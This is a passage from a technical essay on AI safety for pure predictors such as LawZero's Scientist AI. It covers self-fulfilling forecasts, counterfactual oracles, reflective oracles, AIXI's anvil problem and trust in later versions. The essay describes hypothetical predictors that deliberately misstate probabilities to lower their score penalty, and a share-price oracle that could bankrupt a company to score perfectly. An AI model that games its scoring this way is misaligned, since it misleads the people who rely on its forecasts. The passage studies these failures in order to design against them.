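$$f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8\,(3p^2 - 2p^3)$$

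An announcement of 0 leaves a risk of 0.1, and an announcement of 1 raises it to 0.9. In between, the curve is S-shaped and steepest in the middle, where many depositors are undecided. Setting *f*(*p*) equal to *p* and factorising gives

$$(p - 0.5)(p^2 - p + 0.125) = 0$$

so the self-consistent answers are 0.5 and about 0.146 and 0.854. The predictor could truthfully say that the bank will probably survive or that it will probably fail.

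We can't choose between 0.146 and 0.854 on accuracy, because the expected Brier penalty of a self-consistent answer *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.125 for both. For 0.5 it is 0.25.

A forecaster that wanted the lowest expected penalty would announce none of the three. Its penalty, as with the festival, is

$$L(p) = (p - f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1 - f(p))$$

which is lowest at about 0.03, where the true risk is about 0.10. The forecaster gives up about 0.005 for being wrong, but the calmer depositors make the outcome easier to predict, and the total falls from 0.125 to about 0.097. The mirror image near 0.97 scores equally well, with a true risk of about 0.90.

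Setting the slope of *L* to zero shows where the error comes from:

$$f(p) - p = f'(p)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p\right)$$

Here *f*′(*p*) is the slope of *f*, or how strongly people react to a small change in the figure. The best-scoring answer is off by this slope times its distance from one half. It can be self-consistent only if it is exactly 0.5 or people don't react to small changes, and in the bank example 0.5 has the highest penalty.

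Oesterheld and Treutlein prove a general version of this. For any strictly proper scoring rule, some reaction functions have only one self-consistent answer, and that answer doesn't get the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent. They also give an upper bound on the error, which for the Brier score and a yes-or-no question is the size of the right-hand side of the equation above. The forecaster in the bank example is therefore as inaccurate as the bound allows.

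Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and Treutlein construct rules that make the error arbitrarily small if there is a limit to how strongly people react. But the penalty for the same mistake then varies exponentially across the range, so a forecaster might care a lot about accuracy near 2/3 and hardly at all near 1/2. These rules still favor either the highest or the lowest self-consistent answer. For questions with three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

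To see how large the errors might be, they generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for questions with five possible answers and computed the best-scoring forecast for each. In the 948 runs that finished in time, the straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, and it exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of them. Real readers don't react like random matrices, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the bank's error of 0.07 is not unusual.

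These results are about a forecaster that maximises its score, and such a forecaster is an agent. Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who named performative prediction in 2020, call the best-scoring answer performatively optimal. They call an answer performatively stable if it is the best response to the data it produced. Oesterheld and Treutlein explain that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable answers are exactly the self-consistent ones. Training that treats the data as fixed tends towards these stable answers.

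If the bank's predictor starts at 0.4 and somebody repeatedly retrains it on the results, its prediction moves to 0.38, then 0.36, and eventually settles at 0.146. If it starts at 0.6, it settles at 0.854. Nobody chose either outcome, but the starting prediction determines whether the bank will probably survive.

### Two newspapers with the same predictor

Demski and Garrabrant ask whether an agent, such as a robot, that has an exact copy with the same experiences should reason as if its choice decides what both of them do. Predictors can have copies too. For example, two newspapers might use the same predictor, with depositors responding to the average of the two published figures.

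If the predictor treats the other newspaper's figure as fixed, its own figure has only half the influence. The slope of the reaction is then never above 0.6, so there is exactly one self-consistent answer, which matches the other newspaper's figure when that figure is 0.146 or 0.854. If the predictor instead assumes that both figures move together, it finds all three answers from before. The first calculation does not show that the two newspapers could together have published a different figure and still been right.

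A predictor therefore needs an answer to the question about copies even though it prefers neither result. The Scientist AI design already chooses one. Bengio and colleagues define how much harm a release would cause using an intervention that changes the answer to one query and leaves the rule for all other queries alone. If the newspapers worded their questions differently, this check would treat the two figures as independent, although the same program had produced both.

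### Four ways to answer

Suppose the bank would fail with probability 0.3 if nobody published anything. Researchers have proposed at least four ways to handle a question like this, and they lead to different announcements:

| Method | Announcement | Risk of failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as if nobody will read it | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Let audited code pick the least harmful self-consistent answer | 0.146 | 0.146 |
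| Pick the self-consistent answer that commits to the least | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Report the least self-consistent interval | 0.146 to 0.30 | 0.146 to 0.27 |

The last row assumes that the reaction to an interval lies somewhere between the reactions to the single figures in it.

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody would read the answer. A mechanism occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and the oracle is scored only on those occasions, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compares this with a system that predicts share prices and is scored on what happens after people have read its predictions. If that system predicted that a share would soon be worthless,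 the prediction might bankrupt the company and earn a perfect score.

The original design maximises a reward but doesn't need one. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) concludes that a sequence predictor without a utility function can use the same counterfactual method. The method also avoids the 0/0, because answers do sometimes go unread. It is a form of random exploration that tries only one alternative, leaving the answer unread.

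Heitzig objects that the answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who reads it knows that the premise is false. In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks an oracle how likely a start-up is to succeed, and investors will also see the answer. With no information, the chance is 0.4. If the oracle announces 0.4, people lose some enthusiasm and the chance falls to about 0.31.

For warnings, though, the answer that assumes nobody will read it may be the useful one. An engineer who asks whether a dam will burst wants to know what will happen if nobody repairs it, and hopes the repair will make the forecast false. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, likewise says that predictions of future risks should be self-negating. The objection therefore applies mainly when the user wants to know the risk that remains after people have reacted.

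The method also has practical difficulties. Holtman notes that people who see a blank screen may consult a second oracle, so they may have a forecast even when nobody reads the first oracle's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that the method's safety depends on how multiple oracles interact. If two oracles hide their answers at different times, each learns from a world that the other has influenced.

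A system also has to learn what happens when the screen is blank, but hiding real answers is a serious drawback if people need them. Holtman suggests using past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer would have given them as little information about the current question as a blank screen.

Bengio and colleagues still take the readers into account. Each question about what would follow a given announcement has a single posterior answer, so the problem of several correct answers, or none, arises only when the Scaffold has to release one figure. The Scaffold's audited criteria may include preferring the self-consistent answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm, which is 0.146 if failure is the harm.

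This is a decision about what happens to the bank, so the design moves the choice out of the Predictor but doesn't eliminate it. The move is deliberate, and a rule in code is easier to inspect than a preference hidden in a network. But even a technical criterion can have large consequences. When no answer is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold to release one that roughly minimises the gap between the announcement and the resulting risk. In the regulator example, with figures rounded to two decimal places, the smallest gap is 0.31, at an announcement of 0.49, which leads the regulator to do nothing and the bank to fail with probability 0.8. An announcement of 0.50 would have a larger gap, 0.45, but the regulator would rescue the bank.

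Fornasiere and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the choice could be made without regard to consequences, for example by picking the answer that commits to the least about the future. If this means the most uncertain answer, it is 0.5 for the bank. Such a rule doesn't favour any particular outcome, but it still raises the risk of failure from 0.146 to 0.5 when a lower figure would have been just as truthful. Someone who knew the rule could also try to change which answer is picked by changing how depositors react.

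Heitzig wants to remove the choice by reporting a set of probabilities. In the start-up example, announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 makes that figure correct, though 0.8 is precarious because a small deviation grows. Requiring only that the chance of success after announcing a set *C* lies in *C* does not remove the choice. The set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet this requirement, and no set contained in both does, so the oracle would still have to choose. The whole range from 0 to 1 also meets it but gives the founder no information.

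The stronger condition allows for readers who narrow the set down and act on part of it:

$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}$$

Here *C*′ is any part of *C*, including the empty set, which stands for giving no answer. *f*(*C*′) is the chance of success if people act on that part. *C* must contain every such value *f*(*C*′) and no others. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that there is a smallest such set. The oracle can build it from the empty set by adding *f*(∅), the chance of success if it gives no answer, then the values of *f* for every part of the result, and so on. In some cases it also has to add the limits that these values approach.

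If the answer has to be an interval and the reactions are well behaved, the interval runs from the risk when nobody announces anything to the self-consistent answer that repeated announcements would reach from there. For the bank, this gives 0.146 to 0.30. If the risk without a forecast were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the interval would run from 0.6 to 0.854. The risk without a forecast therefore settles much of what the choice used to settle.

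The start-up example is messier, because Heitzig assumes that a wide range unsettles the founder. Starting from 0.4, the smallest set covers everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some isolated points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although both would be correct if announced. Heitzig offers a variant that must include every self-consistent figure, and for the start-up it runs from 0.10 to 0.90. Somebody still has to decide between a narrow answer that omits some possibilities and a wide one that gives little information, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision. The designers can make that decision once, in advance, so the oracle has nothing to choose when a question arrives.

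One can also change the readers' reactions instead of the predictor. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people decide how they respond to each prediction. If deposit insurance calmed depositors enough to reduce the 0.8 in the bank's reaction function to 0.3, the only self-consistent answer would be about 0.11. Oesterheld and Treutlein similarly suggest using a model that reports self-consistent answers only where there is exactly one and it is desirable.

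All four methods require knowing how people would react to something that may never happen. The counterfactual oracle requires this for silence, the Scaffold and the blind rule for every figure they might release, and Heitzig's method for sets of figures as well. Heitzig lists this as an open question because a predicted reaction can be checked against an outcome only for the announcement somebody actually makes.

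The part of decision theory that deals with hypothetical actions therefore still applies to a predictor, including the question of what its copies would do. The instruction to pick the best result applies instead to whoever decides which correct answer to publish, as do the problems of threats and commitments.

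## What does a predictor have to know about itself?

A predictor needs a model of the world that includes its own figures to work out how depositors will react when one is published. Demski and Garrabrant class such problems as embedded world-models, the group that depends least on the reasoner having a goal. In these problems, the reasoner is part of the world it describes and smaller than that world.

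### Predicting a world that is missing from the hypotheses

Realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses, usually fails for a reasoner smaller than the world. This does less damage to prediction than one might expect. Suppose a predictor mixes several hypotheses and gives hypothesis *h* the prior probability π(*h*). The probability it assigns to the data *e* is a sum over all the hypotheses, and one term of that sum is π(*h*) × *h*(*e*). The sum can't be smaller than any of its terms, so

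$$P(e) = \sum_{h'} \pi(h')\,h'(e) \;\ge\; \pi(h)\,h(e)$$

Taking logarithms to base 2 and reversing the signs gives

$$-\log_2 P(e) \;\le\; -\log_2 h(e) + \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

The left side is the predictor's total logarithmic penalty, in bits. The first term on the right is the penalty *h* would have received on the same data. The predictor therefore never falls more than log₂(1/π(*h*)) bits behind *h*. If *h* has a prior of 1/1024, the limit is 10 bits in total, which averages less than 0.003 bits a day over ten years of daily forecasts. The limit holds even if none of the hypotheses is true, because the proof does not refer to the true world.

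Solomonoff's mixture includes every computable way of predicting. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that we shouldn't necessarily think of AIXI as assuming that the world is computable, since it assumes only that competing predictors are. The choice of universal computer, which determines how long each program is, also matters little for prediction. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), a different choice changes the number of wrong predictions on any deterministic computable sequence only by a constant.

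AIXI's actions have no such protection. The proof compares penalties on the same data, but an agent that turns left never sees the data it would have got by turning right. Demski and Garrabrant mention two optimality results for actions, both of which assume realizability. The first is that AIXI earns the highest expected reward if its environment really does come from Solomonoff's distribution, which is almost the definition of AIXI. The second covers a version that acts somewhat randomly, and applies only in the long run.

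A predictor has the same difficulty when its forecasts change events. Suppose the festival forecaster has announced 0.9 for ten years, and nine of the ten festivals sold out. Its total penalty is about 4.7 bits. A rival that privately said 0.01 each time would have a penalty of about 60 bits on the same ten festivals. But if the organisers had published the rival's figure instead, no festival would have sold out, and the rival's penalty would have been about 0.15 bits. The guarantee ensures that the forecaster did well on the events that happened, but another forecaster in its place could still have done better.

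This is a serious gap for an agent, which is supposed to find the actions that lead to better results. It is closer to an advantage for a pure predictor, because a forecaster required to match every rival on the events that rival would have caused would have to look for the most predictable future and bring it about.

### What a small penalty leaves out

A predictor can be accurate in this sense and still make large errors of other kinds. Suppose a predictor has only two hypotheses about a fair coin, with equal starting weight. One gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by nine. When heads is two ahead, the odds are 81 to 1 and the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.89. When tails is two ahead, it gives heads 0.11. Because the coin is fair, the lead keeps changing and the posterior swings back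 and forth forever. Heads comes up only half the time when the predictor gives it a probability of 0.89. Yet the predictor's total log loss is never more than one bit above that of the better hypothesis.

A predictor can also be wrong about causes. A model in which a falling barometer causes storms predicts the weather just as well as one in which low pressure causes both, but the first model would wrongly predict a storm if someone pushed the needle down.

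Penalties don't reveal errors about things that nobody observes, such as whether the claims in the Scientist AI's records are true. Suppose a newspaper falsely reports a bridge closure every Friday, and all the predictor's hypotheses imply that newspapers are truthful. The predictor will learn to forecast the Friday reports perfectly and conclude that the bridge closes on Fridays.

Bengio and colleagues therefore require realizability instead of relying on bounded loss, meaning that at least one of the Predictor's causal models must be correct. They point out that the models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific theory. That is a good reason to think that the Predictor's hypotheses include a correct description, but it doesn't show that the Predictor could work out what the description implies.

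Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes. A weather service that has the right equations and measurements but hasn't finished its calculation is in this position. The equations either imply rain tomorrow or they don't, but the service needs a probability until it finishes, even if it has no goal. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything its beliefs imply. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable set of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. A reasoner that starts with a prior over mathematics and updates on each new proof therefore has no correct hypothesis to converge on, and its probabilities can swing wildly. They describe logical induction, a method from 2016, as an early attempt at a better standard, which is roughly that nobody should be able to exploit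 the reasoner using only bets that are quick to work out. The Scientist AI Predictor has the same problem, since the exact posterior gives 0 or 1 to any statement the data settle, and *Q* may not have had time to compute which. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this kind of uncertainty to future work.

### Connecting the world to the data

Solomonoff's method predicts a stream of data without any account of where in the world the data arrives. Naturalized induction is the problem of learning a world-model that includes the learner as a physical part. Soares found this problem hard even to state. Solomonoff could test a predictor against every computable environment, but almost none of those environments contain the predictor. Restricting the test to those that do would require a satisfactory definition of what it means for a world to contain a given algorithm, and nobody has one.

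Even a simple predictor needs to connect its model of the world to its data. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* illustrates this with a reasoner called Cai, which must predict the next colors in a sequence of cyan, yellow and magenta. Cai supposes that it is the central tile in a grid of nine, where each tile is black, white or gray. It also supposes that the colors arrive in groups of four because it has four neighbors. A theory of how the tiles change can't predict the colors without a bridging hypothesis, which specifies how the tiles' physical states correspond to Cai's data.

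More than one theory can do this. One has a simple bridge, in which black tiles appear as cyan, white as yellow and gray as magenta, but its laws for the tiles need several exceptions. Another has a single law, that neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades, but its bridge needs an exception because gray tiles to the north look black. Both theories fit all the colors so far but give different predictions for what comes next.

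A predictor therefore has to weigh simple physics against a simple bridge between that physics and its experience, although it has nothing to gain from either. Without a penalty for complicated bridges, it could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each atom to some experience. But if it allowed only the most trivial bridge, it would have to conclude that the world consists of colored patches.

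In the Scientist AI design, the records supply part of the bridge, since each one identifies who claimed something and where. The Predictor also needs a bridge in the other direction, from its answers to the figures that people read. Bengio and colleagues provide this by building the Predictor's language in layers. The lowest layer contains ordinary statements, such as that a bank will fail. The next adds a statement about each binary digit of each released answer to a question in the lowest layer. The third covers answers to questions about answers, and the layers continue without end. The Predictor can then treat a released figure of 0.9 as an event like any other.

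### The anvil problem

Limiting a predictor's computing power can exclude it from its own hypotheses. Soares imagines a version of Solomonoff's method that considers only programs of fewer than *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps between observations. Running all of them takes roughly *t* × 2ˡ steps. If *l* is 20 and *t* is 1,000, each prediction takes about a billion steps, a million times the limit for any single program. A program that simulates a world containing the predictor would have to perform those billion steps, so the predictor gives its own existence a probability of zero.

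The bounded-loss argument implies that this need not ruin the predictor's forecasts. A short program could predict most things well while treating the computer as a box that uses electricity and sometimes prints a number. But no program on the predictor's list could describe what the box is calculating.

*The Problem with AIXI* argues that an agent could destroy itself if its model of the world leaves it out. None of AIXI's hypotheses describes the calculation by which AIXI chooses its actions, so none can describe an event that alters or stops that calculation. In the anvil problem, an approximation of AIXI running on a real computer might evaluate the option of dropping an anvil on that computer. Under every one of its hypotheses, it would go on choosing actions after the anvil fell.

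According to the post, more data would not fix this. If AIXI had a scanner that read its computer's circuits, it would learn to predict the scanner's output, but it would still assume that damage to the circuits couldn't corrupt its memory. Adding a "death" signal to the possible observations wouldn't help much either. For any program that prints only 0s and 1s and then switches to the new signal, there is a shorter program that keeps printing 0s and 1s, so AIXI would never strongly expect the signal.

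Some commenters thought the problem was less serious. One who had discussed it with Hutter reported Hutter's view that it wouldn't matter in practice, because an agent with a camera would watch its own hand write on paper and form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. Another commenter noted that some programs in AIXI's mixture run forever without printing anything more, so AIXI does give some probability to its observations ending. These replies show that AIXI could learn to expect a broken arm or an end to its observations, but they don't give it a way to represent a fault that leaves it running and makes its later reasoning wrong.

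A pure predictor has no interest in surviving and can't drop an anvil on itself, so the practical danger mostly disappears. But it would still answer some questions about itself badly, such as how many forecasts it will issue during a storm that is likely to cut its power, or whether a faulty memory chip has made yesterday's answers unreliable. The second question matters more for the Scientist AI, because the Scaffold relies on *Q* to judge whether *Q*'s own answers are safe to release. If *Q* can't represent its own faults, it can't allow for them in that judgment.

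### A world without the predictor

A critic of an earlier description of the Scientist AI raised a broader version of this problem. If a predictor reasons as if it didn't exist, or as if its words had no effect, it forecasts a slightly different world. In that world, its electricity and chips are used for other things and its scientists work on something else, which affects the economy and the weather. People also want predictions in order to act on them, so they need to know what effects the answers will have.

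How much a predictor loses by leaving itself out depends on the question. Suppose it runs in a data center that draws 100 megawatts from a grid supplying 20,000. Its forecast of total demand would be half a per cent too low, which is tolerable, but its forecast of the data center's own electricity bill would be useless. Its heat would eventually change the details of the weather, but no forecaster could get those details right anyway. The largest errors would come from ignoring how readers respond to its forecasts, as the bank example shows.

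Bengio and colleagues already require the Predictor to forecast the effects of released answers, so this part of the objection fails if the training works. Their method doesn't cover the effects of computing an answer, because setting the answer to 0.9 in the model leaves out the electricity used and the heat produced in calculating it. But the Predictor could learn about these from records of the building that houses its computers, as it would for any other building, without having to identify the building as its own.

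A predictor does have to recognise itself in at least one ordinary situation. Suppose the evidence moves it from even odds to a probability of 0.7, it releases that figure, and a newspaper repeats it without naming the source. If the predictor's next version treats the newspaper as an independent source of the same strength, the odds go from 7:3 to 49:9. The probability rises to 0.84, although nobody has learned anything new. Recording the source of every claim, as contextualization requires, prevents this double counting only when somebody knows the source.

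### Reflective oracles

A predictor that is part of what it predicts may have to predict its own output first. It can't always do this by simulation. A program can contain a complete copy of its own code, but if it runs the copy to find its own output, the copy will run another copy, and none of them will ever finish.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this loop with an idealised device. The oracle *O* takes a program *M* and a probability *p*, and answers whether *M* returns 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The program *M* is free to consult the oracle too, even about itself. The oracle must obey two rules:

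$$P(M = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M, p) = 1$$

$$P(M = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(M, p) = 0$$

If the two probabilities are equal, it may answer at random.

Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will return 1 with a probability above 0.5, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always return 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always return 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 half the time, and both answers are acceptable. The same method works for other thresholds. For a threshold of 0.3, the oracle has to answer yes 70 per cent of the time.

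Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle obeys the rules for every program that is certain to finish and return 0 or 1. The oracle's answer is about a probability, so this doesn't defeat the contrary box. Someone who had to name the box's actual choice, on a slip the box would read, would still be wrong every time.

The definition and the existence proof don't use preferences. The paper introduces utility functions only later, to build agents that consult the oracle, and shows that these agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. A predictor doesn't need the utility functions or the agents, but it still has the problem that several answers can be self-consistent. For example, a program that returns the oracle's answer about its own output could return 1 with probability 0, 0.5 or 1.

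The main drawback is that the construction requires unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a computer could approximate one such oracle with guesses that eventually settle, though the method doesn't show when they have settled. They consider a version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. But a reasoner with unlimited computing power has no logical uncertainty, so the construction solves self-reference by assuming away another of the group's problems.

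### Treating one's own output as data

A more direct approach is to have the system predict its own outputs along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter analyse a version of AIXI that puts its actions and observations into one sequence and applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole sequence.

This can fail even in a very simple world, where each observation just repeats the action before it and a person would notice the pattern almost immediately. For some sequences of actions, the mixture's probability for the correct repetition never converges to 1. Bounded loss doesn't rule this out, because it limits only the total loss on actions and repetitions together. The mixture can offset bad predictions of the repetitions with unexpectedly good predictions of the actions.

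The failure requires a worst-case sequence of actions that no program could generate. AIXI is harder to compute than any world it considers, so its actions come from outside its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them, but they don't know whether this version of AIXI would ever produce such a sequence. An exact Solomonoff predictor that counted its published answers as data would be in a similar position even though it maximises nothing, because it too would be harder to compute than any of its hypotheses.

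Wyeth and Hutter also prove that, with a small correction, the mixture eventually learns any deterministic computable world that keeps producing observations, whatever the actions are. They doubt that this extends to worlds with an element of chance, but the question is open. The mixture's probabilities can add up to less than one because some programs stop printing, and the correction rescales them to add up to one. If the mixture gives 0.6 to a 1 and 0.2 to a 0, the correction divides both by 0.8, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. But the missing 0.2 was the probability that the data would end, so a system that needs to know about itself loses the part of the mixture that could have represented an anvil.

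### A mixture of whole universes

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also predict actions and observations together, but choose the hypotheses so that the system itself can be among them. Each hypothesis λ is a whole universe, which gives a probability for the system's next action *a* and for the observation *e* that follows. If *h* is the history so far and *w* is the weight of each universe, the mixture ρ has two parts:

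$$\rho(a \mid h) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h)\,\lambda(a \mid h)$$

$$\rho(e \mid h, a) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h, a)\,\lambda(e \mid h, a)$$

The first formula is the self-model, which predicts what the system will do, and the second is the environment model, which predicts what will happen next. The weights in the second formula depend on the action *a*, so the system learns about the world from its own actions as well as from what it observes. For a predictor, the action would be publishing an answer.

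Suppose the two newspapers that share a predictor are about to publish a risk for the bank. In one possible universe, predictors of this type publish a high figure with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.2. Both universes start with a weight of 0.5, so the chance that the other newspaper publishes a high figure is 0.55. When the predictor publishes a high figure itself, the weight of the first universe rises to about 0.82, and the chance of a high figure in the other newspaper rises to about 0.77. A system that learned only from its observations would have stayed at 0.55. A prior that favors short descriptions encourages this kind of reasoning, because the description of a universe that runs the same program in two places has to include the program only once.

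The main convergence theorem requires the true universe to have some positive weight *w* in the mixture (a "grain of truth"). The mixture's probabilities then converge to the true ones for the whole future, even if the world keeps changing, and the total loss is at most proportional to log(1/*w*). The self-model converges too, so the system comes to predict its own behavior correctly. None of this requires rewards, which Meulemans and colleagues introduce to define the best action. Their results about how similar agents come to cooperate do depend on rewards. A system whose only action was to publish answers could keep the mixture and the convergence theorem and drop the rest.

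It would be much harder to include the true universe among the hypotheses, because that universe contains the system, and the system's answers depend on the mixture. Adding the universe changes the mixture, which changes the answers, so the universe just added may no longer be the true one. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this circle in two ways. They extend reflective oracles, and they introduce the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can consult. They prove that such an inductor exists, but the proof doesn't show how to run one.

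Better self-knowledge can make some answers worse. The mixture has to give every action some probability to avoid dividing by zero, and Meulemans and colleagues note that including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. Suppose a predictor always publishes 0.1 as the bank's risk, and every universe in its mixture except the random one gives zero probability to its publishing 0.9. If it were asked what would follow if it did publish 0.9, it would move all its weight to the random universe and treat the bank's failure as a coin toss. LawZero's interventions avoid this because they don't count the answer as evidence, but for the same reason they would leave the estimate for the second newspaper at 0.55.

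### Counting copies

The two newspapers also raise the problem of anthropic reasoning, which is what a reasoner should conclude from its own existence when there may be several copies of it. Suppose a company tosses a fair coin, runs one copy of a predictor if it lands heads and 99 copies if it lands tails, and asks every copy for the probability of tails. If the company adds up the Brier penalties of all the answers, the best answer is 0.99, because most of the answers come from the world with 99 copies. If it instead averages the penalties within each world first, the best answer is 0.5.

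An agent might try to settle this by asking which answer would lead to better bets. A predictor doesn't bet, so its designers have to decide whether accuracy means being right in most answers or in most worlds. The choice is implicit in the Scientist AI design, where the posterior depends only on the prior, the dataset and the question. The fact that a particular copy is running therefore doesn't count as evidence, and every copy would answer 0.5 unless the dataset or the question contained some clue about the coin.

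## Does a predictor need to trust its later versions?

A predictor may have to reason about its own later versions, which will have seen more data and may disagree with it. In the 2018 list, such problems belong to robust delegation, in which an agent builds a more intelligent successor to serve its goals. MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, the part of the original series that covers these problems, compares them to royal succession and to organisations that lose sight of their purpose over time. It also argues that building a successor is not deeply different from keeping one's own goals stable, because an embedded agent's future self is another part of its environment.

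A pure predictor has no goals to pass on to its later versions, but the question of trust still applies to its beliefs. If a better-informed later version would give a different answer, should the current version adopt that answer?

### Trusting a successor's reasoning

Someone driving to a new city plans the route in advance but not every movement, and trusts themselves to handle the details as they come up. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of trust Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent should be able to trust its future self to apply its intelligence to the agent's goals without predicting exactly what it will do. Standard Bayesian decision theory can't model this trust because it assumes that an agent already knows everything its beliefs imply, so an agent that knows its future self will act rationally can also work out what that self will do.

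An agent that relies on proofs faces the Löbian obstacle. Suppose it wants to build a successor that will act only on what the successor can prove from the same axioms. To trust the successor, as LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains, the agent would have to prove that the successor's conclusions will be true. This means proving "if the axioms prove *S*, then *S* is true" for every statement *S*. By Löb's theorem, which also led the agent to take five dollars instead of ten, a system that can prove this about *S* can prove *S* itself. The agent could then prove any statement, including 2 + 2 = 5, so a consistent agent can't trust a successor with the same axioms in this way. It could trust one with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

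An agent that trusts its future self without any reason runs into the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it trusts that its future self will press the button, so it puts this off and never does it.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason with probabilities. They define trusting another agent as not preferring to modify it when given the opportunity. They sketch proofs that certain expected-utility maximisers would have no reason to modify themselves. Their most realistic proof allows each modification to change the agent's response to only one observation. It also relies on an assumption they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

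By this definition, a pure predictor trusts every successor, even a broken one, because it has no preferences about what anyone does to it. For a predictor, a more useful test is whether it should adopt the successor's answers.

### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for this, the reflection principle:

$$P_{\text{now}}(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = q) = q$$

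If you suppose that your later probability for *A* will be *q*, your probability for *A* on that supposition should also be *q*. You don't have to know what *q* will be, so you can follow this rule even if your later version reaches conclusions you can't predict today.

The newspaper example shows how this works. Today's predictor gives the bridge a 10 per cent chance of being closed and hasn't read the newspaper. The later version will have read it, and will give a probability of 0.82 if there is a report of a closure and about 0.02 if there isn't. The chance of a report is 0.098, so the average of the later answers is

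0.098 × 0.82 + 0.902 × 0.02 ≈ 0.10,

which is today's probability. If somebody told today's predictor only that the later version says 0.82, it should move to 0.82 too, because the later version would say that only after reading a report.

The same argument works whenever the later version starts from today's probabilities, keeps all of today's information and updates by Bayes' rule. Any evidence that would lead the later version to assign probability *q* would lead today's version to do the same. So if today's version learns that the later version assigns *q*, it is justified in assigning *q* too, even without knowing what the evidence was.

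### When not to defer

The principle fails if the later version will have forgotten something. In an example by the philosopher William Talbott, someone who has just eaten spaghetti is certain of it, but expects to have forgotten that dinner a year later. They will then give it only a modest probability, based on how often they used to eat spaghetti, but that is no reason to be less certain tonight. Similarly, suppose a predictor trained on the report gives a probability of 0.82, and the newspaper then withdraws its archive. The next version, trained without the archive, will give 0.10, but today's predictor should stay at 0.82.

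It also fails if something might corrupt the later version. Suppose a fault has a 5 per cent chance of making the later version output 0.82 regardless of its input. The probability that it outputs 0.82 is now 0.95 × 0.098 + 0.05, or about 0.143. The probability that it outputs 0.82 and the bridge is closed is 0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.081. Today's predictor should therefore move only to 0.081 / 0.143, or about 0.57, if the later version outputs 0.82. Even a small risk of corruption matters a lot here because a genuine 0.82 is rare.

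A third failure arises because the predictor is part of the world it predicts, so its published figures can change the outcome. The regulator rescues the bank whenever the published risk is at least 0.5, which makes every published figure wrong. If today's predictor learns that its later version will publish 0.3, it should expect no rescue and put the risk at 0.8, however well informed the later version is.

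Trust between versions also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A series of predictors that answered 0.5 to every question would satisfy the reflection principle, since each version would agree with the next. This resembles the procrastination paradox, except that the predictors keep putting off examining the evidence.

### More time to think

A later version may also have worked out more from the same data because it has had more time. The argument from Bayes' rule doesn't cover this, since it assumes that today's version has already worked out what each piece of evidence implies.

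Logical induction does cover it. A logical inductor is a computable reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and four colleagues prove that its probability today comes to match the average of what it expects to say later. Once it has learned how its own expectations work, it never expects to raise or lower its probabilities on balance. They also prove a self-trust theorem, which says roughly that

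$$P_{\text{now}}(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) > p) \gtrsim p$$

The symbol ≳ means "at least", apart from an error that shrinks to nothing over time. A logical inductor assigns *A* a probability of at least 95 per cent conditional on its later assigning *A* more than 95 per cent, even if its current unconditional probability for *A* is low.

Trust in later versions has a sensible exception for paradoxes. Let *A* be the statement "the later version will give this statement a probability below 0.5". If today's version has the information that the later probability will be exactly 0.5, it should give *A* a probability near 0, because *A* is then false. If it has only the information that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it can't determine whether that probability will be below 0.5, so it gives *A* a probability of about 0.5. The theorem therefore gives today's version only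 limited-precision access to the later beliefs, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains.

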